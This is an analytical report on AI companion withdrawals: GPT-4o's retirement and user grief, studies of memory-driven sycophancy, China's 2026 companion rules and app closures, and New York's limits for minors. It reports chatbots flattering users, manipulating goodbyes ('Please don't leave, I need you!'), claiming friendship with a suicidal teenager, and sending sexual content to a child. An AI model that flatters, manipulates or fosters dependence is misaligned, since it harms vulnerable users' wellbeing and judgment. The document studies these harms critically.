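Software developers could still use GPT-4o, but not the version ChatGPT users had last used. Wu reports that OpenAI withdrew developers' access to the matching version on 17 February, so the most recent one left was a fixed copy from November 2024. The replacements did not last long either. The January notice had cited GPT-5.1 as one of the models with a better personality, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 as retired on 11 March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced another change of default on 6 August.

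### What users said they had lost

Two studies have analysed posts with the hashtag #keep4o on the social network X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and agreed closely on how to label them. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories.

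Some users tied their companion's identity to GPT-4o itself. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", a clear case of identity discontinuity. Lai found few accounts of users moving their companion to another service, perhaps because they did not believe the companion could survive the move.

People also seem to have been angry about losing the choice of model, separately from losing a companion. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% included demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Posts about lost choice were not reliably more likely to express grief or attachment. These are only associations, and the posts came from just 381 accounts.

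Wu covered a longer period, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Software based on GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and 22,879 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Each could count towards two reasons:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the replies | 30.6% |
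| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |

Users mentioned the style of the replies almost three times as often as personalised help and shared history, the category that includes memory. This fits the idea that they mainly missed GPT-4o's manner. But the two categories are hard to separate, because a phrase like "It understood me" could refer to either, and 63% of the posts about shared history also mentioned trust or the relationship.

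The sorting was not very reliable for the category that includes memory. In a preliminary check of 200 posts, agreement on that category between one human coder and a majority of five language models scored 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Wu had not finished checking the other parts of the analysis. People who use a protest hashtag are likely to be more upset than ordinary users. These accounts also posted about ten times each on average.

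Users may also have been wrong to call the newer models colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, rejects in its title the usual explanation that the models became less empathetic. A reply can still seem cold to someone used to different jokes, endearments and phrasing, even if a clinician would consider it equally empathetic.

The average reaction seems to have been milder among ChatGPT users than among Replika users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* compares Reddit posts about Replika's 2023 update with posts about OpenAI's move to GPT-5. Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion was completely gone. On both services, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health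 and to long for the old version. What someone used the chatbot for may therefore matter more than how its maker marketed it.

Some GPT-4o users also had to defend their grief. In about 13% of the posts that made a specific demand, users objected to the stigma attached to them or their relationships with AI. Wu notes that a member of OpenAI's technical staff had publicly hoped that GPT-4o would die soon. If users met that kind of response from friends as well, their grief was disenfranchised.

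### The same memories in a different voice

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o without deleting what it had stored about users. The software adds memories to the prompt, so GPT-5 could receive the same note about Maya that GPT-4o had received. The January 2026 notice did not announce that memories or past chats would be deleted. Deleted memory alone therefore can't explain the sense of loss.

Memory may still have mattered. Shared history may have helped people become attached, and a new model may use the same notes less often or less gracefully, so a user could feel forgotten even though the notes were intact. Neither study of the hashtag checked what ChatGPT still had stored about the people who posted. OpenAI also took away people's choice of model and disrupted their work at the same time, which makes the effect of the change in warmth hard to isolate.

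### Memory can make a model more flattering

Stored information can itself change a model's manner. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students in the United States. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Other readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. They counted a model's reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

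With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile, a summary of a student's chats, raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The students' full conversations had a much smaller effect on these three models, of 2 to 12 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly with either the profiles or the conversations.

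*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models agree with a user when the situation does not justify it. Researchers at Meta wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with an invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised unjustified agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase. The effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

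The way a system stores memories can make the problem worse. Suppose a user insists that antibiotics will cure viral pneumonia, and the chatbot explains that they do not work on viruses. A memory system may keep the user's belief and drop the correction. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, identified this kind of loss as the likely main cause of errors in three commercial memory systems, including Mem0.

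When GPT-5.2 had the full chat history, it switched to the user's mistaken view on 5.7% of the moral questions it could answer correctly by itself. With stored memories instead, it switched on 18% to 41% of them, depending on the memory system. The rate on science questions rose much less, from about 1% to about 3% or 4%. Mem0 did much better on moral questions when the simulated user had accepted the correction, which suggests that Mem0 mainly recorded what the user said.

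Memory also helped when the stored belief was correct, leading models to fix 72% to 87% of the moral answers they had previously got wrong. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), another test of memory and sycophancy, describes the underlying error as relying on a stored belief when the task calls for facts or newer information. For example, a companion should remember that a user prefers gentle criticism, but it should not treat that preference as a reason to tell her she was right.

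These experiments used synthetic conversations or memory systems built by researchers and other companies, so they do not show how much ChatGPT's own memory makes it flatter people. But they suggest that when a company turns memory on, it may also make its chatbot more agreeable. Users may grow fond of the chatbot for that reason.

### OpenAI's measures of emotional reliance

Before the OpenAI and MIT trial, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to The New York Times. By October 2025 it had estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of emotional reliance, according to The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, which describes such reliance as leaning on an AI instead of real-world support. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

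The estimate is far below the 25% of users in the survey that Shi and colleagues cite, but the survey counts people who have sought comfort from a chatbot at least once, while OpenAI's estimate counts those who show signs in a given week that it is replacing other people. Like the Replika chat histories, OpenAI's data can miss harm that users never mention.

OpenAI also trained its default model to discourage exclusive attachment, with clinicians helping to define what is unhealthy, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. US Senate testimony by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, illustrates the danger. Shi and colleagues recount that the chatbot claimed to know him better than his brother did and called itself "Still your friend". This single case cannot establish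 how often this happens or what caused his death.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Star, experts found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in high-risk conversations. These results cover mental health emergencies as well as reliance on ChatGPT.

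OpenAI built a test in which a language model grades whether a reply breaks the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. OpenAI used it to compare the August and October versions of GPT-5, so the results do not directly show how GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o.

All of these tests assess what ChatGPT writes, so a reply that encourages someone to phone a friend can pass whether or not they make the call. Reducing bad replies is useful, particularly in a crisis, but OpenAI has not shown that doing so made its users less dependent.

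### A safer model or the same one

The argument for replacing GPT-4o is that a model known for flattery was giving emotional support to people in distress. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy reliance, was less sycophantic, and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. Users' protests do not refute the argument for replacement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its removal, in which case the protests would result from the problem.

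People also object to losing things that are good for them, so the warning can't settle the matter. Many of the users Lai studied had spent months building GPT-4o into their work, and they disliked the replacement for practical reasons. Others believed its support had helped with their anxiety or depression. For them, a model with better average scores was not necessarily an adequate substitute.

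Safety concerns also do not fully explain OpenAI's decisions. The company restored GPT-4o to subscribers for six months, and its notice of the final retirement cited low use and better alternatives, not emotional reliance. If OpenAI thought the model was too risky for some people, it could have explained this and offered them help with the change. Without that concern, it had less reason to remove the model overnight in August.

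Users asked for more than continued access to GPT-4o. Of the 27,560 posts in Wu's sample that made a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, 42% asked for continued access, and about 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement. OpenAI could answer for its decisions and offer a fairer transition while still retiring a model it considered unsafe.

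Nobody knows whether more time would have reduced the distress. Researchers could have studied this after the partial return in August 2025, when subscribers got GPT-4o back and free users did not. The two groups differ in other ways, but a study could have followed attached users in both for six months and compared their loneliness, ChatGPT use and contact with friends. No such comparison appears to have been published.

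## China's 2026 rules and the shutdown of companion characters

Rules specifically for AI companions took effect in China on 15 July 2026. Around the same date, three of the country's most popular chatbot apps, ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, closed the features that let people create companion characters or talk to ones made by other users. All three apps are general assistants like ChatGPT. Chinese companies call the characters "agents", but China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) distinguishes them from agents that carry out tasks such as shopping.

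Doubao's users could choose a character's identity, tone and way of speaking, and each character had its own memory of past conversations, according to IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026). For three months after the closure, people could still read what their characters had written but could not get a reply.

### What the rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, is a Japanese translation of all 32 articles. The measures cover AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research unless these also involve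 such interaction.

The word "sustained" was added after the December 2025 draft, which covered emotional interaction of any length (国家互联网信息办公室 [Cyberspace Administration of China], 2025).

The main duties for companions are:

| Article | Duty of the provider |
|---|---|
| 8 | Do not pander to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships |
| 10 | Do not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence |
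| 13 | Comfort users in extreme distress, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a life is at risk |
| 14 | Do not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and get a guardian's consent before offering under-14s any other companion |
| 16 | Let users copy and delete their conversations, and get separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information in them |
| 18 | Tell users they are dealing with AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use |
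| 19 | Provide an easy exit, and do not prolong the conversation when a user asks to leave |
| 20 | Tell users before ending a service, or promptly announce the end if advance notice is impossible |

In the translation, Article 8 bans providers from pandering to users in a way that makes them dependent and so damages their real relationships. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a broader ban on services that induce dependence "or" harm relationships. Under the translated wording, an adult can be deeply attached to a companion without the company having broken the rule.

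The two-hour reminder applies to every user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the translated rules, the notice specific to those users is a prominent reminder that AI wrote the replies.

Article 19 addresses the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in Replika and other apps. A companion that answered "I have to go" with "Please don't leave, I need you!" would probably violate the article.

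No article of the rules mentions persistent memory or limits how long a companion may keep information. Memory still affects which services the rules cover, because it helps make an emotional interaction sustained. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026), says a work tool would break the rules if it quietly added "emotional memory" and gradually became a companion. Article 16 gives users control over chat logs and other past interaction data, but it does not specify whether this includes facts a memory system has extracted from that data. If those facts are not included, one could remain in memory after the user deletes the message it came from, as can happen in ChatGPT.

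If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can fine it up to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. These sums are trivial for ByteDance or Alibaba, but regulators can also order a company to stop the service.

### How the closures unfolded

Yuanbao was the first to close its characters, after a notice in mid-June (李, 2026, *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务*). Qwen closed its humanlike and user-made characters on July 10, five days before its remaining agents (IT之家, 2026, *阿里千问：拟人化互动类智能体、用户自建智能体7月10日下线*).

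| App | Notice | Closed | What users could save | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Mid-June | 30 June | Conversations, on their own devices | None |
| Qwen, humanlike and user-made characters | 4 July | 10 July | Exported conversations and copied settings | None |
| Qwen, other agents | 4 July | 15 July | The same | None |
| Doubao | 3 July | 15 July | Screenshots or exported text | Conversations readable until 15 October |

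Users therefore had between six days and about two weeks to prepare. According to Doubao's notice, users could no longer view or recover anything in the app after 15 October, and Doubao would handle the data under its privacy policy. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that Doubao would permanently delete the data on that date, but Doubao did not promise this in its notice.

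Doubao's notice directed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app for companion characters, where they could create new ones. Reports differ on what users could bring. 虎嗅网's *你的AI对象，要被强制"下线"了* (2026) reports that they could move some data but not the memory of past conversations. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) describes an official option to select chat records by hand and import them into a separate app. Both accounts may be right, since importing old messages as text does not recreate the memory system that had selected and used them.

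Tencent later closed another service more slowly. It announced on 8 October that Yuanqi, its platform for building agents, would close on 9 November. Users could keep running their agents until then and export settings, workflows and conversations until 9 January 2027, according to *腾讯元器将于 11 月 9 日停止服务，所创建智能体将不再可用* (杨, 2026). Tencent may have allowed more time because companies relied on Yuanqi agents, many of which answered customers on business accounts. People who had confided in a Yuanbao character got about half as much notice and could not export anything after the closure.

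### What the law required and what the companies chose

The Measures did not require Doubao, Qwen or Yuanbao to stop offering companions to adults. Huang Wenhong, a researcher interviewed for 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), says the rules set limits on humanlike services without holding back custom agents. ByteDance kept Maoxiang open, and the companion app Zhumengdao continued after requiring adults to verify their identity. The three assistants also closed agents for practical tasks, although the Measures largely exclude such agents, as 甄 (2026) points out in *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行*.

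In their notices, Doubao cited "product function adjustments" and Qwen cited upgrades and maintenance, and neither blamed the law. Outside experts thought the timing was linked to it. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长* (宋 and 温, 2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said the main reasons were compliance costs and uncertain risks. He noted that people disagree about what counts as emotional interaction, so a cautious company may prefer to suspend everything. Zhang thought the platforms had too many user-made characters to check one by one.

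An industry specialist told 李 that the companies had not finished the safety assessments the rules required. An internet commentator suggested to Ma and Zhang that the services may also have earned too little to justify the effort. Nobody outside the companies knows how much each reason mattered.

The government shares some responsibility for the blanket closures. The Measures provide for different levels of supervision for different services, but regulators had not published the detailed standards by early July, according to 吕 (2026), in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”*. A company with millions of characters therefore could not be sure which ones it was allowed to keep.

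The government is harder to blame for the short notice. It published the final rules 96 days before they took effect, and Doubao told its users on the 84th day. The company may have spent much of that time looking for a way to keep the feature, but it could have warned users earlier that their characters might be shut down.

### What users told reporters

The Associated Press story *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (ABC News, 2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. She compared the loss to parents forcing a couple apart, and said ByteDance's other app was just not the same.

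Sixth Tone interviewed a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, also surnamed Li, who may be the same woman. Her companion was Scaramouche, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*. She started using Doubao's characters as a stressed student and was soon chatting for more than five hours a day. She said Scaramouche pulled her out of self-doubt and helped her care less when people were unkind. She described the companion as helpful and its removal as harmful, though five hours a day could be a sign of dependence.

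Another woman, surnamed Chen, told Sixth Tone that she had become addicted to chatting. She had based a Doubao character on a former boyfriend she could no longer contact, entering details of his personality and uploading recordings of his voice. She and the character exchanged more than 35,000 messages in about eight months. She had hoped to say things she had kept to herself, but the character made her cling harder to the past. It was more attentive than her boyfriend had been, and she came to value it above her memories of him.

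Chen felt addicted to her companion character and grieved when it was shut down. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid to create another version on a different platform, but neither felt the same. She said she would willingly pay for the feature if Doubao brought it back.

Others had used companions to cope with a death. Yang Shuming's boyfriend died in a car accident in late June, and she made a character with his voice and their shared memories. Four days after she finished it, she learned that it would be shut down. 中国新闻周刊's *擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) reports that she felt she had lost him again. 澎湃新闻's *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026) describes Luo Mengmeng, whose character was based on her grandfather. She stayed away from it on the day before it closed, like someone afraid of needles looking away before an injection.

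Li Ziyi mentioned to her companion that she loved crayfish, and a week later it suggested them for lunch. She told 中国新闻周刊 that a living person might not have remembered. Wu Han's companion, a "gentle older sister", had comforted her since 2024, but in April 2026 it turned cold and refused her hugs. Wu suspected that the company was already adjusting its characters before the rules took effect. Many Replika users had a similar experience in 2023, when their companions lost their warmth but remained available.

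These interviews are good evidence that some people grieved, but not of how common grief was. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, according to Sixth Tone, and nobody has published how many had companions or were distressed to lose them. 冷杉RECORD spoke to just over ten people. Like the Replika interviews, these probably left out people who had lost interest.

### Grief that people hide

The accounts fit the idea of disenfranchised grief. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that society does not recognise grief over these closures. She believes people can recover only once others acknowledge their distress. That may be too strong, since some people recover from losses without telling anyone, but secrecy can keep a mourner from being comforted by others.

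冷杉RECORD describes a restaurant owner in Shandong who had told nobody about her AI partner. On their last evening, they were discussing what to eat when the companion asked for her beef stew. She wrote back telling it to wait for her to come home, but the message failed because the platform had already removed the character. For weeks afterwards, she read their old conversations at night until she fell asleep. Because she had kept the relationship secret, her friends would have had no reason to ask how she was.

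Users who protested in public often avoided admitting to grief. Some told 冷杉RECORD that they were not emotionally dependent and were defending their digital intellectual property. They may have been sincere, since many had put months of writing into their characters. But because the law treats dependence as a danger, admitting to missing a companion may also seem to support the regulator's case.

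### The case for the rules and the case against sudden closure

In its published explanation, summarised by 李, the Cyberspace Administration accepts that companions can help care for older people and children, but cites risks to minors' health, information security and users' lives as reasons for regulation. 宋 and 温 recount a 2025 report about a chatbot that sent sexual content to a girl who had told it she was ten, and led her to cut her wrist. According to 冯, reporters who tested several companion apps in spring 2026 could skip the youth mode with one tap and found offers to unlock intimate scenes for money.

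Xin Yanyan of Fudan University defends the rules on broader grounds in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). She argues that people tell companions their most private thoughts, which lets a company profit from the data and lets the AI find and exploit emotional weaknesses. She also worries that lonely people will lose the correction that other relationships provide. But she asks how far a company can intervene without undermining the user's autonomy.

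Companions use guilt to delay goodbyes, and Kirk and colleagues' trial found that a warmer manner increased attachment. But the trial found no average harm to health over a month, so it gives little support for removing companions from adults in general. The case for restrictions is stronger for children and for manipulative design, and the Measures regulate both directly.

Critics of the closures mostly accepted that companions needed rules. Users quoted by 吕 suggested identity checks to protect minors, or a paid service for adults. The closures were poorly targeted. After 15 July, 冯's newspaper still found sexualised preset characters on a smaller companion app, even though Doubao had removed both study helpers and comforting "older sisters".

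Age is also a crude way to decide who needs protection, since a bereaved 30-year-old may be more vulnerable than a contented 17-year-old. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, propose also considering a user's mental state. But a company could identify the bereaved user only by examining very private conversations, which would worsen the privacy problem that Xin describes.

The available evidence does not show whether the closures did more harm than good. They clearly upset some users. They may also have freed others from a habit that was displacing friends or sleep, but those users would have little reason to join a protest or contact a journalist. To weigh the two effects, researchers would have needed to compare people who lost a companion with similar people who kept one. That comparison was also missing after GPT-4o's withdrawal.

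### What a company should owe users at the end

Article 20 requires notice but sets no minimum period. A minimum of one month would be reasonable when a company closes a companion by choice, since Tencent gave at least that much notice for Yuanqi. A month gives people time to save conversations, arrange other support and decide how to spend the last days. Some may find the wait painful, as Luo did, but they can stay away, a choice they wouldn't have if they learned of the closure too late.

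Companies also need to make it easy to export conversations. Article 16 gives people the right to copy them, but copying a long history by hand is impractical. If a screen shows five messages and each screenshot takes ten seconds, saving Chen's 35,000 messages would take more than 19 hours. A company should provide the whole history in one file, along with the character's settings and everything its memory system has stored about the user. The file should come with a plain privacy warning, because some people upload such histories to other apps to revive a companion.

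Transferring a character is much harder. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) explains that a character's personality depends on its written description, the language model, the memory system and the safety rules. A transcript of past conversations therefore cannot determine what the character will say next. 冷杉RECORD reports that some users refused to move their companions for this reason.

A general right to transfer characters would also affect other people. One student interviewed by 冷杉RECORD was attached to a character another user had created, so she may not have had access to its full description. Chen's character used a real man's voice, and there is no sign that he had agreed. A company could reasonably let people move characters they wrote themselves but refuse to pass on a cloned voice without permission.

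Bankruptcy makes all these duties harder to enforce. The American company Character.AI, with about 12 million monthly users, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. 爱范儿 reports that if no buyer appeared, users would still be able to export their data, but the company had not promised that they could move their characters to another service. A company that has run out of money may have only days to wind down its service, as owners of the robot Moxie discovered. Regulators could require companion companies to build the export tool at launch and set aside enough money to run it for a few months.

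A company that is still running the service can easily give users a chance to say goodbye. Many would probably take it, as many did at the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial. The company should announce the exact hour of closure so that nobody is cut off mid-conversation, and should say in its own name that it decided to close the service. The companion should not beg for its life or claim to be afraid, because that would make the farewell another manipulative goodbye.

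Support is the least developed of these duties. Article 13 requires companies to respond to users in crisis while the service is running, but no article requires help for people distressed by its closure. Chen Yu proposes that platforms give users ways to mourn, save memories and move characters. At a minimum, a company could tell users that grief over a companion is a known reaction and list crisis lines and counselling services. Nobody has tested whether this reduces distress, but it would cost little and is unlikely to do harm.

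### When keeping the companion may prolong dependence

Chen's case shows the main danger of making characters easy to transfer. She wanted to move on from a former partner, but the character kept her attached to him. Moving it to Maoxiang might have spared her some grief in July but prolonged what she called an addiction. For Yang, who had lost her boyfriend only weeks earlier, a copy of him might have eased the first months or made it harder to accept his death. The two women's accounts aren't enough to tell which is more likely.

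Closure did not end Chen's dependence either, since she promptly paid for a replacement. An abrupt ending can send people to another app, possibly one with weaker safeguards. A company could instead wean users off, as Bickmore and Picard suggested for advisers like Laura. For example, a user could choose shorter conversations over the final month, then keep a readable archive without an active character. An archive may also keep someone attached, as the restaurant owner's nightly reading suggests, but unlike an active character, it does not reply or ask the user to stay.

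Companies should therefore treat export and transfer differently. Everyone should be able to keep their own conversations, because these may matter to them whether or not the attachment was healthy. Companies should transfer an active companion only if the user asks, and only after explaining plainly that it may behave differently and checking that the user wants to continue. They should not transfer a minor's virtual partner at all, since the Measures prohibit such services, but a child who loses one may need more help than an adult would.

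## New York's limits on memory and simulated feeling for minors

A New York law restricts both memory and simulated feeling in companions for people under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. China's rules ban virtual partners for minors but do not limit what a companion may remember.

### Who must comply

The law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines "AI companions" broadly, as any generative AI system that people can write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Both ChatGPT and Replika fit this definition.

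Supporters wanted this breadth. *Advanced AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, says more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companion ones. It argues that children who start with schoolwork and move on to personal topics tend to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend.

The law exempts three kinds of system: customer service chatbots; tools for efficiency, research or technical help; and systems that businesses use internally. The first two are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. A bank's chatbot that discusses only accounts is therefore exempt, but a general assistant is not. There is no separate exemption for schools, so a reading tutor that will also chat about a pupil's weekend probably has to comply.

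A company may offer a user the restricted features only after checking that the user is not a minor. Brinsa (2026) sums this up in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* as "every user gets the child's version until proven an adult". A company that removes the features for everyone in the state does not need to check ages.

Until the state issues detailed rules, companies must offer more than one way to prove age. At least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. A user's own word is enough to show that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Companies must immediately delete the information they collect to check age, unless another law requires them to keep it.

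The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data. The law gives families no right to sue.

### The twelve restricted features

| Clause | What a chatbot must not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| a | Suggest that it is a human or living character, real or fictional, or that it feels human emotions |
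| b | State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority |
| c | Present personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even when asked |
| d | Flatter the user or be sycophantic |
| e | Ask about or discuss the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response |
| f | Use older information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters |
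| g | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
| h | Simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in other ways that the attorney general specifies |
| i | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol |
| j | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professionals and appropriate adults |
| k | Put engagement ahead of its own safety limits |
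| l | Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material |

An earlier New York law, from 2025, defined an AI companion partly as one that asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The new law restricts much of that behaviour with users under 18 and comes close to banning companions for them.

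### Emotions, relationships and appeals

Clause (a) applies even if nobody is fooled. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. A Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you; I feel pain, I feel joy". A teenager would probably know this was a game, but the clause covers fictional characters too. Read literally, it also stops a history chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln. A chatbot on another app, Nastia, said it was "not quite human" but felt "very much alive", which would also break the clause.

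If a girl tells a chatbot that her sister Maya is in hospital and it replies "I'm worried about Maya," it is claiming a human emotion. The reply "That sounds frightening" would offer much the same comfort without that claim. "I'm sorry to hear that" is less clear, because it could be a claim to feel sorrow or just a polite phrase.

Clause (b) rules out "as your friend" and "as your therapist". It would have applied when ChatGPT described itself to Adam Raine as "Still your friend". The ban on professional relationships could also affect a chatbot that calls itself a child's tutor or coach, which seems much less dangerous.

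Clause (c) would prohibit a chatbot from saying "Please don't leave, I need you!", one of the goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested on adults. But it may not cover the most effective tactic in that experiment, a hint that the chatbot had something left to say, because such a hint is not obviously an opinion or an emotional appeal. Clause (k) would apply only if the chatbot's attempt to hold the user's attention overrode a safety limit.

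The same clause covers some harmless remarks. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a business group's objection to an earlier version of the bill, gives the example of a tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer". The tutor could instead tell the child that the answer is correct and the second step is clearly explained, which is probably better feedback. A teenager who asks what a chatbot thinks of a novel is harder to accommodate, because the chatbot can describe what critics have said but cannot present a view as its own.

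Clause (e) depends on what counts as a direct response. If the girl writes "I can't stop crying about Maya", asking what is upsetting her most seems to follow from her message. If she asks for help with fractions and the chatbot begins with "How are you coping?", it has raised her feelings unprompted. That question could draw a lonely child into a conversation she did not plan to have, but it could also lead a frightened child to say that something is wrong. New York's 2025 law still requires companions to respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts, but a child may not express them unless somebody asks.

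### What the memory clause restricts

Clause (f) restricts information that meets three conditions. It must concern the user's mental or physical health, well-being or personal matters. The chatbot must have acquired it from the user. And it must date from "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session". In logical form, the chatbot must not use a piece of information if

$$(\text{health} \lor \text{well-being} \lor \text{personal}) \land \text{from the user} \land (\text{age} > 12\text{ h} \lor \text{earlier session})$$

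where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". Because of the last "or", the twelve-hour limit makes a difference only within a single session. Information from an earlier session is off limits even if the child gave it ten minutes ago.

Consider a child who tells a chatbot that she is allergic to peanuts and later asks for a biscuit recipe:

| She mentions the allergy | She asks for a recipe | May the chatbot use what she said? |
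|---|---|---|
| 4 pm | 4.30 pm, same session | Yes |
| 8 am | 9 pm, same session | No, because more than twelve hours have passed |
| 4 pm | 4.30 pm, new session | No, because she said it in an earlier session |
| Monday | Thursday, new session | No, for both reasons |

An allergy is information about physical health, and the clause has no exception for safety. The chatbot could therefore later suggest peanut butter biscuits to a child who assumes it remembers her allergy.

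The company can reduce this danger without breaking the law. The chatbot could ask about allergies before giving anyone a recipe, since that is not a question about emotions. It could put an allergy warning on every recipe, or tell the child that it cannot use what she said on Monday. A parent might also be able to enter the allergy in the account settings, because the clause covers only information acquired from the user. But if the parent and child share an account, it may be unclear which is the user.

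The law poses a more serious problem in a mental health crisis. Suppose a boy writes on Monday that he has thought about killing himself, and on Thursday asks a question that seems ordinary on its own but alarming after Monday's message. OpenAI designed its safety summaries for such cases. Read literally, the New York law would stop ChatGPT from using Monday's message to help him on Thursday. A company might argue that a separate monitoring program is not part of the companion, but the law does not make that distinction.

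The clause also does not define a session. If a user reopens Monday's chat on Thursday, a company might call it the same session, but the twelve-hour limit would still apply. The company would therefore have to remove the restricted information, including any trace of it in the chatbot's replies, before the software sent the old exchange back to the model.

"Matters personal to the user" could cover almost anything a child says about herself, such as her best friend's name, her favourite animal, or a request for short sentences because she is dyslexic. The Business Council calls the twelve-hour limit arbitrary and says it would impair accessibility features and account preferences. The accessibility objection is strong, since a child who needs simpler text would have to ask for it again in every session.

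The clause bans using the information during a conversation but does not clearly ban storing it. A company could comply and still keep years of a teenager's confidences. Those records have a market value. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that one $10 million bid in Character.AI's bankruptcy covers users' chat histories as well as the app. The deal depends on transferring the histories without asking users again.

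### The case for the law

*'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Hochul as saying "there've been too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped". The sponsor's memo, which Brinsa summarises, describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, to make them feel guilty and stay longer. Common Sense Media reports that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had used AI companions by 2025. A third found the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends, and a third had felt uncomfortable with something a chatbot did.

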